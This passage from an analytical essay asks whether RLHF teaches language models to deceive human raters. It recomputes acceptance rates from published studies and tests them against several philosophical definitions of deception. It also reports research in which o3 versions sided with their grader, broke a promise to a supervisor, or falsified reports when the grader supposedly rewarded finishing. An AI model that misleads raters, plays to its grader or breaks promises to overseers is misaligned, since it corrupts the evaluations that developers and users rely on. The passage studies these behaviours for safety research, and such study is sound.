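Researchers who need only a judge's verdicts face a related problem, because training a model can change how often the judge accepts its wrong answers. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) uses human-labeled examples to estimate how often a judge accepts right answers and rejects wrong ones, then uses those rates to correct the judge's estimate of a model's accuracy. Suppose a judge accepts 90% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones, and half of a model's answers are right. The judge accepts 55% overall, and the correction recovers the true accuracy: (0.55 − 0.20) / (0.90 − 0.20) = 0.50. Now suppose training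 makes the wrong answers more convincing, so that the judge accepts 40% of them. Overall acceptance rises to 65%, and the old correction gives an accuracy of 64%, although the true accuracy is still 50%. Researchers therefore have to measure the judge's false-acceptance rate again after training.

### Asking before the answer appears

To find out whether an argument misled a judge, researchers also need the judge's credence before it read the argument. *Position* (2026) describes a similar measurement, in which a model estimates its chance of success on a question before attempting it. Researchers can ask a judge for its credence three times, first with the question, the options and any source text, then with the model's bare answer added, and finally with the argument added.

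Each prompt should start a new conversation so that the judge can't see its earlier numbers or try to defend them. Researchers can't fully prevent this with people. Running the second prompt twice shows how much the stated credence varies when nothing has changed. For a program, researchers can use the first prompt only to ask how likely it is that this kind of model will write a working program for this problem.

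A language-model judge's prior may still differ from a human rater's. The judge's training data may have included the question, and the judge can process all of a 5,000-token story that raters had three minutes to search. If the judge already assigns 99% probability to the right option, its response to a bad argument is weak evidence of how a rater who starts at 50% would respond.

### Can a machine stand in for people?

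The best evidence comes from the programming task in Wen and colleagues' study. Raters' verdicts correlated at 0.63 with other raters' verdicts, 0.59 with the two simple tests that served as the training reward, and 0.49 with true correctness.

A correlation of 0.59 does not by itself show that the simple tests and the raters make the same mistakes. Suppose both accept all of 100 correct programs, and each accepts 30 of 100 incorrect ones. If their mistakes were independent, we would expect them to accept 9 of the same incorrect programs. Their verdicts would still correlate at 0.54, because they agree on all the correct programs.

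Sampling error aside, the raters and the simple tests agree more than correctness alone can explain. The correlation between them is 0.59. If they agreed only because both respond to correctness, it would equal the product of their separate correlations with correctness, which is at most 0.49. Every correct program passes the two simplest tests, so the extra agreement must come from the wrong programs. Raters were more likely to accept a wrong program if it passed the simple tests. A stand-in for people needs to share this weakness, although two tests could hardly capture the rest of what raters noticed, such as confusing code.

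Learned reward models have weaknesses that people do not share. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) varied superficial features of answers, such as length and the use of lists, and found that models trained to predict preferences disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of comparisons. The features correlated at +0.36 with the models' preferences and at −0.12 with people's. Such features therefore appear to raise a model's rating of an answer while leaving people's ratings unchanged or slightly lower.

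A reward model's ranking of an answer can also depend on which model family wrote it. In *One Bias After Another* (2026), familiarity with a model's style was associated with about 1% of the variation in how reward models ranked answers, but with 4% to 16% for answers from some models. Comparing a model with its own earlier version should reduce this problem.

A judge can also be too accurate, because one that catches errors hurried raters miss will underestimate how often those raters are misled. The judge should make the same mistakes as the raters it replaces. Researchers can check this by showing a few hundred wrong answers to both and comparing how much each answer shifts their credence. If the shifts agree, the judge can evaluate the remaining answers. The check has to include answers from the trained model, because the model may have learned to exploit weaknesses that only one of the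 receivers has.

### A receiver without the evidence

The reward models in the reading task never saw the story, which makes calibration misleading. Suppose the language model cannot see the relevant passage either, so half its answers are right regardless of how good its arguments sound. A calibration curve fitted to those answers will be flat and will convert every score to a probability of 0.5. The arguments will then appear to have had no effect on the reward model, even if they changed its raw scores.

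The raters did change their judgments, because they took fluent, well-supported arguments as a sign that the writer had read the passage. Calibration has removed this mistake, which the study was meant to measure. A calibration curve fitted to arguments by people who had read the passage would preserve it, because a convincing argument from those writers probably was some evidence of a right answer.

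### Can a system with nothing at stake be deceived?

Under Skyrms's definition, deception must leave the receiver worse off. A reward model cannot be made worse off, so it cannot be deceived in this sense. Skyrms wanted his theory to cover bacteria, which have no beliefs, but unlike a reward model, they can die from acting on a misleading signal.

Fallis and Lewis count a signal as deceptive if it makes the receiver's probabilities less accurate and benefits the sender, even if it does no harm. A reward model's probabilities are about what labelers prefer. If it predicts that labelers will like a wrong answer that would persuade them, its prediction is correct, so the answer would mislead the labelers but not the reward model. Conversely, an answer that scores well but that labelers would dislike misleads the reward model, even if every sentence in it is true. RLHF could therefore teach a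 model to mislead people even if the reward model predicted their preferences perfectly.

An LLM judge that states its credence that an answer is correct fits Fallis and Lewis's definition better. An argument can move that credence away from the truth, and the sender gains if the judge's verdict sets the reward. Whether the stated credence expresses a belief is as doubtful as it was for the sender, but the definition applies either way.

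Still, it seems more natural to treat the machine as an instrument. Someone who sets off a smoke alarm to empty a building uses the alarm to deceive the people inside. Similarly, when a judge accepts a bad answer, the error is passed on to the people who can be harmed by it, either the developer who trusts the judge's report or the user who gets the resulting model. A study would therefore record the machine's shift in credence and the people's losses separately.

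### Models that side with their grader

A sender may also learn to act on what it believes its receiver will reward. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested this on versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at four stages of reinforcement learning, before any safety training. They trained two copies of each version on thousands of invented documents, using a different set for each copy. In one set, for example, the grader rewarded double quotation marks in code while OpenAI's leadership wanted single ones. The other set reversed these preferences. They measured reward-seeking by how much the code from both copies followed the grader's preference over the leadership's.

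On average across 14 coding tests, later versions sided more with the grader against users, leadership and an invented European law. When the documents set two of the other authorities against each other, the results changed much less across versions. The team also checked the method on models they had trained to please a known authority. It usually identified that authority, but often failed for the model trained to please users.

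In another test, the model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a file-editing tool, then either keep the promise or break it to finish the task.

| Version of o3 | Promise broken when the grader supposedly rewards finishing | Promise broken when the grader supposedly rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The same pattern appeared in a test where the model could falsify reports. The effect was stronger in a version of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, that other researchers had trained to cheat on its tasks. Changing the documents' description of the grader shifted that model's coding style by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the ordinary version.

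In the promise test, the model made the false promise to the supervisor, not the grader, but its beliefs about the grader determined whether it made a promise it would keep. This mechanism differs from the one in Wen and colleagues' study, where a habit could spread without the model representing its judge. The o3 versions had no safety training and had learned their beliefs from artificial documents, so the percentages do not describe the released model.

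The finding complicates the use of machine receivers. If a model writes differently depending on who it thinks will grade it, the answers it writes for an LLM judge may differ from those it would write for people. Researchers should collect the answers once, with prompts that do not reveal the judge, and show the same text to the machine and the human raters.

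## Do the published results meet the definitions?

In the reading task with the general reward model, Wen and colleagues found that raters accepted 46.7% of wrong answers before RLHF and 70.2% after it. This increase is a difference between two senders, the model before RLHF and the model after it. It does not by itself show that either model misled anybody, because the definitions of deception depend on how a signal changes one receiver's probabilities.

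For example, if raters who saw no arguments would have accepted 80% of the same wrong answers, then both models' arguments helped people spot errors. Nobody tested such a group, so we have to infer what we can from the existing figures.

### Where the extra approval went

Let *a* be the share of answers that raters approve, *c* the share that are correct, and *e* the share that raters misjudge. An approved right answer counts toward *a* and *c*. An approved wrong answer counts toward *a* and *e*, and a rejected right answer counts toward *c* and *e*. In the sum *a* + *c* − *e*, the misjudged answers cancel and each approved right answer counts twice, so

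approved and right = (*a* + *c* − *e*)/2

approved and wrong = (*a* − *c* + *e*)/2

The same formulas work for changes. With the general reward model, approved right answers rose by (9.4 − 1.8 − 7.4)/2 = 0.1 points, and approved wrong answers by (9.4 + 1.8 + 7.4)/2 = 9.3 points. For the other two runs, Wen and colleagues say only that correctness barely increased, so the table assumes no change.

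| Change, in percentage points of all answers | Reading, general reward | Reading, task-specific reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved | +9.4 | +6.0 | +14.3 |
| Correct | −1.8 | 0 (assumed) | 0 (assumed) |
| Misjudged | +7.4 | +15.6 | +14.4 |
| Approved and right | +0.1 | −4.8 | −0.1 |
| Approved and wrong | +9.3 | +10.8 | +14.4 |

The assumption does not matter much. For each point that correctness actually rose, half a point would move from the last row to the row above it. If correctness in the programming task rose by 3 points, approved wrong programs would still have risen by about 13 points.

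Sampling error matters more. If each answer received one verdict, the figures in the last two rows have a 95% margin of error of roughly 8 points. The reweighting adds some uncertainty, because 50 of the 250 questions represent all the questions that only one model got right. If such questions made up 40% of the full set, each of those 50 verdicts would count almost three times as much as each of the others. The calculation also assumes that the 1.8-point fall in correctness comes from the same weighted sample as the other rates. The figures are good evidence that approved wrong answers increased, but they don't rule out an increase in approved right answers.

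### What an approval was worth

To measure how much an approval revealed about correctness, we also need each model's accuracy before RLHF, which Chandna and colleagues put at about 52% for the reading model and 35% for the programming model. We can then assume that the raters' acceptance rate published for questions both models got wrong applies to all of the earlier model's wrong answers.

In the reading task with the general reward, 48% of answers were wrong, and raters accepted 46.7% of those, or 22.4% of all answers. Raters misjudged 40.8% of all answers, so the remaining 18.4% must have been right answers that they rejected. Since 52% of all answers were right, raters accepted the other 33.6%, which is 65% of the right answers. Adding the changes from the first table to these figures gives the levels after training.

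| Before → after RLHF | Reading, general reward | Reading, task-specific reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 65% → 67% | 55% → 46% | 66% → 65% |
| Wrong answers accepted | 47% → 64% | 41% → 64% | 30% → 52% |
| Chance that an accepted answer is right | 60% → 52% | 59% → 44% | 54% → 41% |
| Information in a verdict about correctness | 0.024 → 0.001 bits | 0.015 → 0.022 bits | 0.087 → 0.013 bits |

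The last row shows Skyrms's quantity of information, averaged over acceptances and rejections. Verdicts that were always correct would carry about 1 bit each in the reading task and 0.93 bits in the programming task, so the actual verdicts carried little information even before training.

After training with the general reward, a rater's acceptance of an answer gave almost no information about whether the answer was correct. Learning that a rater had accepted an answer raised the chance that it was correct from 52% to 60% before training, but only from 50% to 52% after. Most of this information was also lost in the programming task.

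With the task-specific reward, the quantity of information rose, but only because accepted answers had become less likely to be right than rejected ones. After training, an accepted answer had a 44% chance of being right, compared with 62% for a rejected one. Reversing every verdict would therefore make the verdicts more accurate, but a developer who didn't know this would see approval rise by 6 points and conclude that the model had improved.

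The estimated false-acceptance rates after training, 64%, 64% and 52% for all wrong answers, are within sampling error of the published rates of 70%, 65% and 48% for questions both models got wrong. This agreement supports the estimates because the calculation does not use those published rates. However, the programming estimates imply that verdicts correlated with correctness at about 0.35 before training and 0.13 after, while Wen and colleagues report 0.49. Their figure may use the five confidence labels or a different mix of programs, but the programming estimates may also be too low.

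### How far the raters moved

Raters had to state at least 75% confidence to accept an answer, so if they began near 50% in the reading task, everyone who accepted a wrong answer lost at least 1 bit. In the programming task, a rater who accepted a wrong program ended up further from the truth unless they were already at least 75% sure it would work before they read it. Such confidence seems unlikely for problems this hard. Raters in both tasks were therefore probably misled many times, including by the models before RLHF.

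The acceptance rate also limits the raters' average credence in the truth. After training with the general reward, raters gave the wrong option a credence of at least 0.75 in 70.2% of verdicts on wrong answers. Even if they gave it 0 in all the others, their average credence in it was at least 0.702 × 0.75, or about 0.53, so their average credence in the truth was at most about 0.47. If everyone started at 0.5, the average log and Brier scores must both have worsened, because for a given average credence, differences between raters can only make those scores worse.

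This is the only one of the six combinations of run and model where the acceptance rate is high enough to show the direction of the average change. That requires a rate above two-thirds, and 70.2% is only just above it, with a margin of error of about 9 points either way. The calculation also assumes that the confidence labels are accurate. Raters read part of the passage as well as the argument, but the passage should usually have moved them toward the truth, so it probably did not cause the loss.

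### The verdict under each definition

The table applies the definitions to Wen and colleagues' original experiment and to Chandna and colleagues' rerun with complete stories. The rerun raised accuracy from 49% to 72% but had no human raters. There is no corrected programming run.

| Definition | Reading, as run | Programming, as run | Reading, with complete stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skyrms | Probably met | Probably met | Unknown |
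| Fallis and Lewis | Probably met, but nobody published the reward for each answer | Probably met | Unknown |
| McWhirter | Fits only if raters had learned the earlier model's habits | Same | Unlikely for wrong answers |
| Godfrey-Smith | Met | Met | Not met at the raters' rates of pay |
| Lang and colleagues | Met if verdicts stand in for credences | Same | Not met unless raters accept over 85% of wrong answers |
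| Berger | Not met in most cases | Not shown | Unknown |

**Skyrms, and Fallis and Lewis.** The programming result fits these definitions best. A program earned 1 if it passed the two simplest tests and 0 otherwise. A wrong program that passed both tests therefore scored above the average for that problem, unless every program the model might write also passed. This meets Fallis and Lewis's requirement that something reinforces the misleading signal. It also meets Skyrms's version of the benefit condition, because a tester who knew the program was wrong would have given it 0.

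Skyrms's definition also requires the receiver to be worse off. A rater who was certain that a wrong program worked earned $1, while a rater who knew the truth could have earned $9. The raters did not supply the training reward, so the result meets the definition only if the model's benefit can come from another receiver with the same weakness. The evidence for a shared weakness is fairly good here, since both the training reward and the raters relied on a few simple tests.

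In the reading task, the benefit is likely but less certain. The reward models did not have the story, so they could not check whether a quotation was invented, and the scores they gave rose during training. But nobody published the scores of individual arguments, so we cannot tell whether the most misleading ones scored above average for their question. We also don't know whether an informed judge would have scored them lower, because nobody tested this.

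These verdicts use the raters' credences. The result changes if we use frequencies instead and treat the option the model picks as the signal. If both options are equally likely to be right, a receiver who knows the model's accuracy loses about 0.06 bits when the model picks the wrong one before RLHF, and less than 0.01 bits after. By this measure, RLHF made the model slightly less misleading because its choice of option became uninformative.

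The verdict can also depend on when training stops, because signal frequencies change during training. In Fallis and Lewis's Game 3, the sender never uses signal 1 in state 2 at first but always does by the end. When the sender uses it in 2/7 of state-2 cases, the signal misleads the receiver. By the end, the signal only rules out state 3, so it no longer misleads. A researcher who tested only the final sender would find no deception, even though the signal had spread by deceiving receivers.

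To apply McWhirter's definition, we need a type of signal that the model sends both before and after training. One rough choice is "an answer that a rater finds convincing enough to accept". In the programming task, such an answer was wrong 46% of the time before training and 59% after. A rater who expected the earlier rate would give the truth too little probability when the answer was wrong, which McWhirter calls misuse. The estimated rate also rose in both reading runs. But the raters had little chance to learn the earlier model's rate.

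To apply Godfrey-Smith's definition, we ask whether raters would do better to respond differently if the model used the misleading signal more often. Under the pay schemes in both tasks, a rater should accept an answer only if it is more likely right than wrong. After training, programs that raters found convincing had a 41% chance of being right. A rater would earn an average of $4.24 by stating complete confidence that such a program worked, and $5.76 by stating complete confidence that it was wrong. The task-specific reading run had also passed the point where rejection pays better, and the general-reward run was close to it, at 52%.

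This criterion is easy to meet when half or more of the answers are wrong. If a model made all its wrong answers convincing, raters would have to stop accepting convincing answers, whatever the model did before. The model therefore meets the criterion even before RLHF, but training took two of the three runs past the tipping point.

All three runs show deceptive inflation as Lang and colleagues define it, relative to the model before RLHF, if we treat each verdict as a credence of 1 or 0. The apparent return is then the approval rate, and average overestimation is the share of answers that are approved and wrong. Both rose in every run. Lang and colleagues also cite the study as evidence in line with their definition. The run with the general reward technically shows overjustification too, because accuracy fell by 1.8 points and rejected right answers fell by 1.9, but changes that small could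 easily be noise.

The gap between approval and accuracy, which shows whether raters overestimated the model as a whole, widened from about 4 to 15 points with the general reward and from 7 to 21 in the programming task. With the task-specific reward, it moved only from −3.5 to +2.5. Raters in that case estimated fairly accurately how many answers were right, but were worse than chance at identifying which ones.

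The reading task fits Lang and colleagues' definition better than it fits their theory. The theory assumes that the policy sees more than the evaluator, but here the raters saw more than the model, so the theory does not explain why this model learned to mislead people.

**Accounts that require a belief.** The traditional account requires an intention to cause a false belief, and the experiment does not show that the model had one. Berger's account requires the model to represent its claim as false. In the reading task, the model usually lacked the information to determine the answer, so it had no basis for representing its claim as false. In the programming task, the failure of Wen and colleagues' probe does not settle what the model knew.

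The expected-surprise standard gives a different result, because an uninformed sender meets it just by making an undecided receiver more confident. By that standard, the reading model deceived the raters who accepted its right answers as well as those who accepted its wrong ones.

### With the stories restored

Higher accuracy makes several of the definitions harder to meet. Before the corrected training, 51% of answers were wrong. If raters accepted 46.7% of those, approved wrong answers would make up about 24% of all answers. After the training, only 28% of answers were wrong, so average overestimation could rise only if raters accepted more than 85% of them. Even an increase to 70%, as in the original study, would not count as deceptive inflation.

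The result under Godfrey-Smith's criterion also changes. As long as raters accepted at least 39% of right answers, a convincing answer would be more likely right than wrong even if they accepted every wrong one, so a rater paid for correct verdicts would have no reason to stop accepting convincing answers. A user who loses twice as much from a wrong answer as they gain from a right one needs a convincing answer to be at least two-thirds likely to be right. If that user found 65% of right answers convincing, they should stop accepting convincing answers once they also found about 84% of wrong ones convincing.

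The definitions from Skyrms and from Fallis and Lewis apply to single signals, so better accuracy does not rule out deception in the cases where errors remain. In those cases, a signal is deceptive if it moves raters away from the truth and still gets an above-average score from the reward model, which now has the story. The second condition should be harder to meet. Chandna and colleagues told their reward model to distrust any quotation that did not match the story word for word, so fabricated evidence would be more likely to lower the score, though a selective quotation could still earn a high one.

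Of the two reading setups, only the corrected one usually gave the model enough information to know that an answer was wrong. Deception may therefore be more likely there under definitions that require the model to believe its answer is wrong, even if raters accept fewer wrong answers overall.

### Would every persuasive error count?

Someone could object that these definitions are far too broad because they would make "deception" just mean "error". Developers train every chatbot on some kind of reward, and every chatbot makes mistakes, some of which convince people.

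Fallis and Lewis rely on the benefit condition to exclude signals that mislead by "mere accident", and it does so for the models that Wen and colleagues rewarded for true correctness. A wrong answer from these models always earned the lowest possible reward, so training never directly reinforced it. Raters still accepted some of the wrong answers, and the false-acceptance rate rose slightly. Under Fallis and Lewis's definition, those answers are persuasive errors but not deception. The informed-judge test also excludes wrong answers that score well only because the reward favors length.

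A popular myth is a harder case. Suppose raters give the myth a credence of 0.8, and a model trained on their approval learns to repeat it with a convincing explanation. The explanation raises their credence to 0.9, and they reward the model because they don't know the myth is false. This meets both conditions even if the model has only seen sources that repeat the myth and internally represents it as true, though most people would then call the model mistaken rather than deceptive.

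Adding a belief condition would exclude this case, but the model's error differs from an accidental one in a way that matters to developers. Training reinforced the error because the raters were wrong, so better-informed raters should make it less common. They would not have the same effect on a mistake that training had not rewarded. It seems reasonable to call the myth functional deception, the term Fallis and Lewis use for insects, and to report separately whether the model had any sign that the myth was false.
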